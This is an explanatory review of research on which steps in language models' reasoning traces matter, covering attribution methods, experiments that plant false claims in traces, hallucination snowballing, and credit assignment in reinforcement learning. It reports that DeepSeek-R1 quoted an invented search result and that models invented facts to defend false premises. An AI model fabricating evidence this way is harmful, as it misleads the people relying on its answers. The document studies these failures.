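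These heads attend most to plans, doubts and self-checks, and little to calculations. In the base-16 trace, they attend most to sentences that start calculations or state key results. Those sentences divide the reasoning into blocks, such as finding the decimal value and counting its bits. Resampling also finds that plans and doubts are important, but it finds that self-checks have low counterfactual importance. A model may need to refer back to a check even if the check never changed its answer.

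Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by switching off 512 heads at a time. Accuracy fell from 64 to 28 per cent when they chose the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37 per cent when they chose other heads, almost all at random, from the same layers. With 256 heads, the two accuracies differed by only about four percentage points. The larger test suggests that receiver heads contribute more to reasoning than typical heads, but it doesn't show that the sentences they concentrate on determined the answer.

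A sentence's position also affects its score. The attention weights from any token add up to 1, so as a trace grows, each earlier sentence tends to get a smaller share. But tokens usually attend more to nearby text, which favours late sentences because they are closer on average to the text that follows. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects had produced their results, but they made only a minimal correction for them.

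### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention weights show where a model takes information from, and an intervention can show whether that information makes a difference. Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to one sentence, run the model over the rest of the existing trace, and measure how much the probabilities for each later token change. They then average these changes within each later sentence. Because the text between the two sentences stays the same, this measures the direct effect of one on the other.

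In the base-16 trace, blocking attention to sentence 12, the doubt about 20 bits, had an unusually strong effect on sentence 43, which restates the conflicting result of 19 bits, and on sentence 66, which explains the difference. Sentence 43 in turn had a strong effect on sentence 65, where the model asks why the two results differ. The method thus connects the early mistake to its explanation more than fifty sentences later, although the link begins at the doubt in sentence 12, not at the false claim in sentence 8.

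Part of this link may come from repeated wording, since sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros. JeaniceK and colleagues found a similar long-range link in the cocaine case, between two sentences that both used the phrase "The prosecution says" and discussed the legal threshold. They caution that the model may have just been copying words. Blocking attention to a whole sentence also creates a condition that did not occur in the network's training, so some of the changes may be side effects.

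The methods rank sentences differently partly because they treat the text after a sentence differently:

| Method | What happens to the later text | Main sentences in the base-16 trace |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The model writes new text | 13, the plan to convert to decimal |
| Forced answer | The model skips it and answers | Probably 41, the first result of 19 bits |
| Receiver heads | It stays as written | Sentences that start calculations or state results |
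| Blocking attention | It stays as written | 12, the doubt, linked to 43 and 66 |

Bogdan and colleagues also compared the attention measures with resampling across all 20 traces. Receiver-head scores had a mean rank correlation of .22 with a sentence's effects on later sentences, as measured by resampling. For blocking attention, the mean correlation was .20, rising to .34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. The comparison did not test how well either measure predicts a sentence's effect on the final answer.

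The correlations were positive in 18 and 19 of the 20 traces respectively, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Noise in the resampling scores would also have lowered the correlations. Still, a rank correlation of .2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. That may be enough to reveal broad patterns across many traces, but it is far too weak to identify the decisive sentence in a single trace.

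In the legal cases, the correlation between attention and a sentence's effect on the verdict was similarly low, at .23. Most sentences with a large effect received less attention than average, because the model attended mainly to recent text. When resampling was used, recalled facts tended to matter more than plans, unlike in mathematics. JeaniceK and colleagues found little overlap between the sentences that different methods ranked highly, though they used different models for different methods.

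### Fitting equations to the effects of removal

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proposes a method, AttriCoT, for explaining the particular sentences a user sees. It divides the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, usually sentences, and measures how the probability of each unit depends on the units before it. For a given unit t, it fits the equation

average log probability of unit t = constant + sum of the scores of the earlier units still present

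To collect the data, the method removes one unit at a time and runs the model over what remains. Each run gives the log probabilities of all the later units, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. The method needs these probabilities, but not the model's weights or activations.

In the standard version, where each run removes only one unit, the fitted score is the drop in log probability when that unit is missing, unless the researcher adds a penalty that shrinks small scores. Suppose that in the Istanbul trace, the tokens of step 4, the withdrawal, have an average log probability of −0.8. If this falls to −2.3 without the false claim in step 2, the claim has a score of 1.5 for the withdrawal. The same claim might score only 0.01 for the final answer. The claim then explains why the model wrote the withdrawal, but has almost no direct influence on the answer.

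The paper tests AttriCoT on traces from four open models and five datasets covering school and competition mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. For each unit, the test removes up to a fifth of the earlier units, choosing those with the highest scores, and measures how far the unit's log probability falls. A larger fall means a better ranking. On school mathematics, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19 per cent higher than the better of two versions of attention blocking, and 1.4 to 2.3 times as high as the best ranking obtained by asking a language model which units mattered. Its lead over attention blocking was smaller on logic puzzles, where blocking was slightly ahead for one of the four models.

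This test favours AttriCoT because both the test and the method remove text and measure log probabilities. The results show that AttriCoT predicts the effects of deleting text from a finished trace, but not that it would find a turning point like sentence 13, whose effect depends on how the reasoning would have continued without it.

The paper names two limitations. Linear equations can express only simple relationships, and the standard version removes only one unit at a time. Both matter when either of two claims is enough for the answer, because each claim then scores zero. A version that needs more computation also removes randomly chosen pairs, one pair for every unit. If a run removed both claims, each would get some credit, but in a trace of 144 units, any particular pair has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of being chosen. This version did only slightly better in the tests.

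### Predicting importance from activations

Probes could further reduce the compute needed to score steps. Once researchers have labelled enough steps with a slower method, they can train a probe to predict the labels from activations the model already computes. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, in the programme of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, applies this to resampling. It reports that small probes can identify the sentences found important by resampling, using many orders of magnitude less compute.

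The paper also argues that this success suggests the resampling scores reflect something real in the model's computation, not just the measuring procedure. That doesn't follow from the probe's accuracy alone. Bogdan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could usually tell from the activations whether a sentence was a plan, a calculation or a doubt. Plans and doubts tend to have high resampling scores, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting a sentence's type rather than its effect in that trace.

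In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) use a different definition of importance, in which a step is important if the model can no longer reach the right answer without it. For each correct solution to a mathematics problem, they looked for a short set of steps that still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts. They also required the remaining text to be reasonably probable for the model, because otherwise one sentence stating the answer would have been enough.

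They removed steps one by one, starting with those that least influenced later text. They measured this influence using the model's gradients, which show how sensitive its predictions are to small changes in the input. On average, 18 to 31 per cent of the steps up to the point where the model could first answer remained. Removing steps in random order usually left slightly more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, also ranked the steps after reading the text. Removing them in that order left 31 to 43 per cent, so its ranking was worse than chance for this purpose.

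Probes trained on the activations then distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gemini, working from the text, reached at most 60 per cent. The probes used only activations from the step and the text before it, so information about the step's importance was available before the model had written anything that relied on the step.

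The comparison overstates the difference between activations and text. The probes were trained on labelled examples, while Gemini had only instructions. Nikankin and colleagues also left out steps that passed the first round of selection but failed the second, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. And probes worked equally well on the activations of a second model that was given only the text of the first model's trace, so the text must contain much of the information, even if a prompted judge fails to extract it.

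Reading the text seems to be a more limited way to judge importance in the resampling sense. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how each step changes the probability that a model will reach its original final answer, and finds that steps with a clearly measurable effect are relatively rare. Two remarks in which the model doubts its own work can look equally important but have very different effects. Models trained to find the consequential steps did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones.

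### Weakening a step inside the model

Removing a step from the text may not remove its influence, because later sentences may repeat its content. Regenerating the later text may let the model make up for the missing step. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoid both problems by changing the model's parameters. They briefly train a copy of the model to make it less likely to write a particular step given the text before it. A penalty during this training keeps the copy's predictions on other traces close to the original's.

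They then take the text before the step, which we can call h, and force the original model to answer from there. With a for that answer, the step's credit is the difference in confidence between the original model and the altered copy:

credit = | log P(a | h) in the original − log P(a | h) in the altered copy |

The method averages the log probabilities over the answer's tokens. It assumes that a model may already have begun to work out its next step before writing it. If the current answer relies on that work, weakening the step should change the model's confidence in the answer.

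Li and colleagues tested the scores on 100 traces, choosing one high-credit and one low-credit step from each. Weakening the high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than weakening the low-credit ones. Accuracy on 25 unrelated questions was similar after both kinds of change, so the high-credit interventions had not simply damaged the model more. In another test, on 50 correct traces, deleting the lowest-credit steps generally preserved accuracy better than deleting steps chosen by the attention they received or by how uncertain the model was while writing them.

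Like counterfactual importance, the score does not show whether a step helped or hurt. It also depends on the answer the model would give before the step, which may be wrong. Just before sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, that answer was probably 20, so the score for sentence 13 would measure the change in the model's confidence in a wrong answer and would not use the final answer of 19.

This method uses little compute once it is set up, but the setup uses a lot because every step needs its own training run. Li and colleagues therefore scored the steps of 1,000 correct traces once, labelled the top 40 per cent as important, and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the labels from the question and the reasoning so far. The predictor is fast enough to use while training a reasoning model, but it can also reproduce errors in the original measurements.

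## Experiments on false claims that are later revised or kept

After a model writes a false claim, it may build on the claim, express doubt about it, replace it or withdraw it. After expressing doubt, it may also generate new arguments for the claim. Researchers study these claims in two ways. Some label the claims in traces that a model wrote without intervention, which shows what usually happens to an error but not what the error caused. Others insert an error at a known place and measure what changes. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a simple version of the second approach, in which researchers insert an unhelpful thought into a model's reasoning and have the model continue from there. The drop in accuracy compared with ordinary runs shows how often the model fails to recover.

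### A wrong title that survived many doubts

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was asked which document RFC 3866 replaced. RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are the numbered documents that define internet standards. The model wrongly gave the topic of RFC 3866 as message identifiers in email, when it is language tags in directory services.

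The model then built on the error by looking for the answer among older email standards. It wrote "wait" and "perhaps" many times, which could look like careful checking, but its doubts were about which email standard had been replaced, and it never seriously questioned the false title. It even quoted an invented search result that repeated the title. It wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

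### How to tell whether a withdrawn claim still matters

A claim can still affect the answer after the model withdraws it. The model may keep a conclusion it had already drawn from the claim, and the claim itself remains in the text the model continues from. Conversely, a model may stop relying on a claim long before the withdrawal appears in the text, as in the base-16 trace.

To isolate this lasting influence, researchers could sample continuations from just after the withdrawal and compare the answers with those from runs in which the model never made the claim. Regenerating the trace from the false claim onwards is less suitable because the result also includes any effect the claim had before the model withdrew it. In the Istanbul example, the chance of a right answer was 70 per cent after the withdrawal and 73 per cent in runs without the claim, so little harm remained.

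Even this comparison mixes two effects, because a withdrawal can help by ruling out a likely mistake. A cleaner test would keep the withdrawal and change only the claim being withdrawn. Suppose the model takes back "Izmir" in some runs and "Istanbul" in others. If it answers "Europe" more often after taking back "Istanbul" than after taking back "Izmir", the content of the withdrawn claim must have influenced the answer. The experiments below mostly record less specific outcomes, such as whether the model has kept or withdrawn a claim by the end of the text and whether the answer is wrong.

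### What became of the errors

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. To study how hallucinations develop, Lu and colleagues used questions based on RFCs, so that they could check the answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and five answers to each.

The first set were look-up questions, such as who wrote a given RFC or which document it replaced. For 439 of the 702 questions, the model gave consistent answers that were wrong at least four times out of five. Lu and colleagues assume that the model had seen these facts in training without learning them properly. As a control, they used 500 "why" questions that the model answered correctly all five times.

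The second set consisted of "why" questions, each with three false facts built in. One asked why certain network nodes must validate a checksum to prevent the forging of an authentication code, although the checksum and the code are unrelated. The model answered each of 863 such questions five times. It corrected all three errors in every answer for only 92 questions. For 484, at least four of the five answers left some error uncorrected.

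GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, then classified each false claim. A claim was adopted if the trace ended up supporting it, corrected if the model replaced it with a new version, and rejected if the model denied it without replacing it.

| Errors | Number per trace | Adopted | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, in control traces with right answers | 0.73 | 74% | 16% | 11% |
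| The model's own, in wrong answers to look-up questions | 6.73 | 46% | 42% | 13% |
| The model's own, in wrong answers to questions with planted errors | 5.25 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Planted in those same questions | 2.95 | 26% | 29% | 45% |

The model corrected or rejected about three quarters of the planted errors but still answered wrongly. Lu and colleagues found that it sometimes recognised a planted error but then invented further facts to make the question make sense. In the checksum trace, the model wrote that an attacker without the secret key could not forge a valid code anyway, which was reason enough to reject the false premise. It then looked for cases where the checksum might still help, and ended up defending the premise. In these traces, the model adopted an average of 0.76 planted errors and 2.94 errors of its own.

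In the first row of the table, traces with right answers had a higher adoption rate, meaning they kept a larger share of their own false claims, than traces with wrong answers. But they contained far fewer false claims, and the ones they kept did not stop the model from reaching the right answer. Whether the model kept a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether the claim did any damage.

### Whether reflection causes the errors

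Traces with wrong answers to look-up questions contained an average of 9.33 reflections, or points where the model evaluated its own reasoning, compared with 4.40 in the control traces. Hedging words such as "perhaps" were also more than twice as common. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucinations, because the model grows more confident in a false claim each time it revisits the claim without new evidence.

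The trace about RFC 3866 fits that description, but the averages have other explanations. The traces with wrong answers were longer, and they contained only about 1.5 times as many reflections per claim as the controls. The two groups also came from different kinds of question. A model may hesitate more over a publication date it can't recall than over a design it can explain, so lack of knowledge could cause both the hesitation and the wrong answer.

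The questions with planted errors allow a somewhat fairer comparison because they were also "why" questions. Wrong answers to them averaged 7.12 reflections per trace, still well above the controls, but a question that contradicts the model's learned information also gives it more to reflect on. Traces were slightly longer for the 92 questions on which the model corrected every planted error than for those on which it failed, so longer reasoning did not always go with worse results.

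To show that reflection causes errors, researchers would have to prevent or add reflections at chosen points and compare the answers. Lu and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that they inferred growing confidence from reading traces rather than measuring it. Their results are good evidence that reflection often fails to remove an error, but weak evidence that it makes errors worse.

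### Correcting a trace partway through

Lu and colleagues intervened on the false claims themselves. They took 40 traces with hallucinations and used OpenAI's o3 model to find the first false sentence in each. They then inserted a correction before, at or after that sentence, worded like the model's own thoughts ("Hmm..."), and removed the text that followed. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the continuation.

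The model accepted the correction as it continued reasoning in about 72 per cent of cases, but ended up reversing the hallucination in only 22.5 per cent. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones. In some traces the model accepted the correction and then made a different mistake, and in others it introduced new errors while dismissing the correction. Lu and colleagues call this resistance "chain disloyalty".

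Several features of the experiment would produce a low figure even if the model readily changed course. The traces came from questions that the original model got wrong at least four times out of five, so they were hard cases. The smaller model may have lacked the facts needed to finish the reasoning correctly. One correction also can't repair a trace that would go on to contain five or six other errors. The experiment included no continuations from the same points without a correction, so it is unclear how many of the reversals would have happened anyway.

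*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* tests models on problems where updated facts conflict with what they learned in training. Supplying those facts could lower performance below the level the models reached without them, and the harm grew with the number of facts. A failed correction therefore doesn't show that the corrected claim was unimportant, because the model may have been unable to infer what else had to change.

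### When the user supplies the error

A false claim can also enter through the question. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 400 mathematics questions along with equations "that can be used to solve the problem". The equations contained typical human mistakes, such as a wrong number or a plus sign in place of a minus. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly without the equations, to separate the effect of the misinformation from an inability to solve the problem.

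| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations, with an instruction to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 96% | 57% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 77% | 26% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 72% | 41% | 27% |

Telling the models that the user might be wrong helped the stronger ones a little and harmed some of the weaker ones. Even with this warning, the models made no correction in 17 per cent of the responses that Feng and colleagues examined. In another 35 per cent, they made a faulty correction that left some errors in place or introduced new ones. The smallest Llama model went from almost never correcting the user to doing so about half the time, but nearly all of its corrections were wrong. A correction in a trace may therefore replace one false claim with another.

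Feng and colleagues then wrote the correction into the reasoning themselves. When the first step of the 11-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning replaced the false equations with the right ones, accuracy rose from 38 to about 77 per cent, compared with 88 per cent without false equations. Later corrections helped less. For the 1-billion-parameter model, a correction inserted after the first tenth of the steps could leave accuracy lower than no correction.

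The likely reason is that later steps had already used the false equations, so the model also had to find and redo everything it had derived from them. But a correction near the end of a finished solution has less reasoning left to affect, so some of the decline would occur however well the model responded. Training can make a model more likely to correct errors early. After Feng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about a thousand examples that began with a correction, it scored 95 per cent with the false equations.

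### The same claim under another label

Special markers in a chat model's input show whether each passage comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these markers affect how a model treats an error. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the model's own thoughts and kept only the problems where the model did not object in the next two turns. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs the claim appeared only among the model's thoughts, while in others an identical copy also appeared as a user message, a calculator output or an entry in the system's memory.

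The table gives the share of arithmetic problems on which the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong:

| Model | Own thought only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (a reasoning model) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

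In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside label significantly raised the rate. Chen and colleagues also repeated the claim among the model's own thoughts, to check whether the second copy helped simply by pointing to the error. That raised Qwen's rate by only about 7 percentage points. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help much either.

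These rates measure only whether the model names the error. The models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the wrong one, so failing to withdraw a claim does not prove that a model relied on it. Relabelling the claim did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers, but with 30 problems per test, a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

In a separate test with Qwen2.5-72B, the label did affect the answer. The model gave the false value as its final answer about 83 per cent of the time when the claim was among its own thoughts, and at most 3.3 per cent when it came from outside. The low rate for outside claims seems to contradict the experiments with false equations, in which models often followed the user. The difference probably comes from how the prompts presented the error. Feng and colleagues offered the equations as a way to solve the problem, while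 Chen and colleagues inserted a bare claim and asked for a check. When Chen and colleagues told the model to treat the memory entry as true and not verify it, the rate at which it adopted the false value rose from 3.3 to 70 per cent.

The researchers wrote the error in this experiment, so the model's "own" thoughts were not really its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) partly addresses this limitation. It reports that 14 open models not specially trained to reason failed to correct an average of 64.5 per cent of errors in their own output, but reliably corrected the same errors when they came from outside. The models also caught some of their natural mistakes when someone else presented them. The problem may be smaller in models trained to reason. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the planted error every time, regardless of its label.

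A model may leave an error in place because it did not notice that something was wrong, could not find the faulty step, or could not repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes measuring these abilities separately, and suggests that stronger models make fewer simple slips, so their remaining errors are harder to correct. Chen and colleagues had already located the error for the model, so their results are better evidence of its willingness to reject a false claim than of its ability to find one.

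### Errors that lead to more errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) popularised the idea that one false claim produces others. The paper introduced three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent. Many of these errors therefore came from justifying an answer already given rather than from a lack of knowledge.

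*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures this snowballing in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. It compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim:

relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

Across all responses, the ratio rose from 1.28 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 2.85 in the largest (8 billion). Part of this rise occurred because some topics were harder than others. In responses with both kinds of claim, where the model evidently knew something about the topic, the ratio rose less, from 1.08 to 1.71.

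The paper concludes that topic difficulty does not explain the effect. But neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, and a model may know the main events of someone's life but nothing about their early career. Several false claims in a row about that career would raise the ratio even if none of them caused the next. The ratio can also grow with model size because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, which lowers the denominator.

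Planted errors avoid this problem. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as new words arrived. The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They counted a later turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

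The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This differs from ordinary compounding, where a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, but its accuracy on each step stays the same. Here, accuracy on each step fell. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models continue the pattern in the history, so errors there make further errors more likely. Larger models coped better with long error-free histories, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

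An error can thus do harm even if no later step uses the false value, and tracking where that value reappears would miss this effect. The experiment varied the share of errors over a whole history, so it doesn't show how much a single error contributes. It also didn't include histories in which the model had noticed and withdrawn its mistakes, and these might set a different pattern for later steps.

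Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern. The models also no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. The second explanation would not apply to errors within a single trace, where the model can still see all its earlier reasoning.

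### Spotting a false claim as the trace unfolds

If early corrections work best, a system would ideally detect a hallucination while the model is still writing. Some methods are too slow for this because they compare many sampled answers. In the RFC experiments, semantic entropy, the most accurate of seven detection methods, could take two hours to process about a thousand tokens.

The researcher who led those experiments later worked on a faster approach. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two probes trained on the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe estimates whether the current sentence introduces a false or unsupported claim. The other uses the first probe's output to estimate whether false premises have come to dominate the reasoning so far. This second score can fall again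 if the model repairs its error. Claude 4.5 labeled more than 200,000 steps, and people checked a sample.

At the end of a trace, the second probe correctly classified the reasoning as hallucinated or not in 78 per cent of cases for the Llama model, 76 per cent for Qwen and 88 per cent for the distilled DeepSeek model. But about 73 per cent of the Llama traces and 67 per cent of the Qwen traces were hallucinated, so always guessing "hallucinated" would have been nearly as accurate on Llama and somewhat less accurate on Qwen. The DeepSeek result is much stronger, since only about half of that model's traces were hallucinated.

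On the Llama model, the sentence-level probes caught early errors least often. They found about a third of the false steps in the first third of a trace, but more than 80 per cent of those in the last third. They therefore missed most errors at the stage when a correction would probably have helped most.

In the example traces, the second score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that hallucination is a lasting state that isolated corrections do not easily remove. If so, a withdrawn claim might keep its influence for some time. However, the training method penalised the second score for staying below the sentence-level alarm but not for staying above it. This may have made the probe slow to register a recovery, even if the model had already recovered. A high score after a withdrawal is therefore a reason to test the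 rest of the trace by resampling, but not evidence that the claim still affects the answer.

### The claim, the missed check or the prompt

The experiments with false equations show why blame for a wrong answer often can't be divided into separate shares. For the 11-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the false equations from the prompt raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points, and correcting them in the first step raised it by about 39. Both the prompt and the missing correction made a large difference, but adding the two figures would count much of the same loss twice.

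A wrong answer should be attributed to the prompt when the model would have answered correctly without the false premise, especially if the prompt presents that premise as reliable. DeepSeek-R1 answered 500 of 540 sound "why" questions about RFCs correctly every time, but fully corrected only 92 of 863 questions with planted errors. The second test was stricter and used different questions, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap. To attribute a particular wrong answer to the prompt, an investigator would still need to ask the same question several times without the planted errors.

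Blaming a missed check for a wrong answer requires evidence that the model could have recognised the error and that recognising it would have changed the answer. GPT-4 met the first condition for most of its snowballed claims, since it recognised them as false when asked about them separately. The second condition is often not met in the relabelling experiment, where models worked out the right result without mentioning the false claim, although leaving the claim uncorrected makes their traces misleading.

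An error is best attributed to the original false claim when the prompt was sound and the model had no way to detect the mistake later. The false title of RFC 3866 is probably such a case. Longer reasoning could not supply a title the model had never properly learned, and without a way to look it up, the model should have answered "I don't know." If a model drops a false claim before using it, as in cases of pre-emption, the claim may have had no part in the answer, but the experiments with long histories show that the lack of a visible link does not prove this.

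## Training experiments: does finer credit produce better models?

Developers mostly want a reasoning model to answer correctly more often, so they can judge a credit rule by the accuracy of the model trained with it. They train copies of one model under different rules and compare the copies on new questions. This comparison tests whether crediting single steps is worth the extra computation. It is much weaker evidence about which steps mattered, because a rule can credit the wrong steps and still improve the model.

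### One reward for the whole trace

GRPO turns the reward for each answer into a single advantage by comparing it with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Leaving aside some safeguards against large changes, training then moves the model's parameters in this direction:

update = advantage × sum over all tokens of ∇ log p(token | text before it)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. A positive advantage therefore makes every token in the trace more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

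Training on a successful trace that contains a withdrawn mistake, like the one about Istanbul, therefore reinforces the mistake too, most strongly on hard questions. The Istanbul trace had an advantage of 1 when four of eight answers were right. If it were the only right answer of the eight, its advantage would be (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.6. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

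Over enough traces, failures that contain the false claim outweigh these successes, but the number of traces needed is a practical problem. Zhang considers GRPO workable for shorter reasoning, where few decisions are critical, but much less informative for agents. If a long run fails because of one wrong tool call at the third turn, GRPO penalizes the dozens of sound actions after it equally.

### Rollouts in place of a critic

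PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method than GRPO, can give each token its own advantage by training a second network as a critic. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO's credit as fine but dependent on a critic that is hard to train accurately, and GRPO's as coarse and based on the final reward. It proposes assigning credit to segments, which are longer than tokens but shorter than a whole trace.

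Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, keep PPO and replace its critic with rollouts. Their method, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, which the software divides into steps.
2. From the start of each step, the model writes nine separate rollouts to the end.
3. The share of those rollouts with the right answer becomes the estimated value at that point.
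4. Each step's advantage is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and all the tokens in the step receive that advantage.
5. PPO updates the model on the original solution. The rollouts serve only to estimate values, so training neither reinforces nor discourages their text.

The experiments used two small models (RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B) and two sets of math problems (MATH, which has competition problems, and GSM8K, which has easier school problems). Every method started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from 64 solutions per question. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved in one attempt.

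| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO beat PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points and GRPO by 5.2 to 9.6. The comparison with PPO is unusually well controlled because the two runs differed only in how they estimated values, and both used settings tuned for PPO.

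The extra rollouts made each training update up to five times slower for the small model and up to two times slower for the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH with a ninth as many updates for the small model and a little over a third as many for the larger one. On the same hardware, it reached that accuracy 3 times as fast for the small model and 1.5 times as fast for the larger one. It also doesn't keep a critic in memory, which saves 112 gigabytes when training a 7-billion-parameter model.

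These savings may not carry over to long reasoning. If each sentence counted as a step, a trace of 144 sentences would need 1,296 rollouts. Rollouts would average about half the trace's length, so the model would have to write roughly 650 times as much text as the trace contains. Using longer steps would reduce this amount but make the credit coarser.

### A critic that predicts well and ranks badly

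Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the estimates directly. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, they ran 256 rollouts from each point and treated the average as the true value. PPO's critic came within 0.05 of that value at most 65 per cent of the time, while VinePPO's estimates did so 70 to 90 per cent of the time. An average of nine rollouts can get no closer to a true value of 0.5 than 4/9 or 5/9, both just outside that margin. Most of VinePPO's accurate estimates must therefore come from points where the outcome was less uncertain.

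A second check is more relevant to assigning credit. The model generated five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, and each method had to pick the one with the highest true value. The critic did little better than chance for most of training, while VinePPO usually picked correctly.

Yet the critic looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in outcomes. The two results are compatible because a critic can explain much of the variance by detecting which questions are hard and which solutions have already gone wrong. But ranking next steps requires distinguishing between continuations of the same text, where the differences are much smaller.

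VinePPO's credits for any single trace are still noisy. In the Istanbul trace, the false claim lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.20, a credit of −0.4. An estimate from two sets of nine rollouts would have a standard error of about 0.21, so it would nearly always be negative. The plan in step 1 raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.60, but the standard error would be about 0.23, so the estimate would often have the wrong sign.

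Training can tolerate these errors because they are random and tend to cancel over thousands of traces. Even with one rollout per point, RhoMath reached 19.9 per cent on MATH, compared with 18.1 with the critic. It reached 21.2 with three rollouts and 23.0 with nine. Explaining a single trace would take far more rollouts than training on it.

### Three sources of step labels

A process reward model can score steps without new rollouts at every update, but it must first be trained on labeled steps. People can supply the labels. In PRM800K, a public collection of roughly 40,000 solutions to mathematics problems, annotators marked the first error in each solution. Labeling with rollouts is cheaper, and Math-Shepherd used them to label the steps of 445,000 solutions automatically. But this method can mark a false step as correct if the model often recovers from it.

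Jia and colleagues use a third source, which they call learnable credit assignment, or LCA. The training data show only whether each solution reached the right answer, and the scorer has to work out for itself where the failed ones went wrong. It reads the solution up to each step t and estimates the probability pₜ that an error has occurred by then. A formula combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

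prediction = Σ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ / α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ / α)

The weights favour the points with the highest estimated error, and the temperature α controls how strongly. For example, if the estimates for a four-step solution are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the formula gives 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2, compared with a plain average of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9. Training then compares the prediction with the actual result and makes the largest adjustments at the points with the most weight.

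When Jia and colleagues simply took the maximum, which fits the principle that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step, the scorer learned to give a useful estimate only at the last step. The text up to that point includes the entire solution, so the scorer could predict the result without finding the error. The softer weights prevent this by giving every point some influence.

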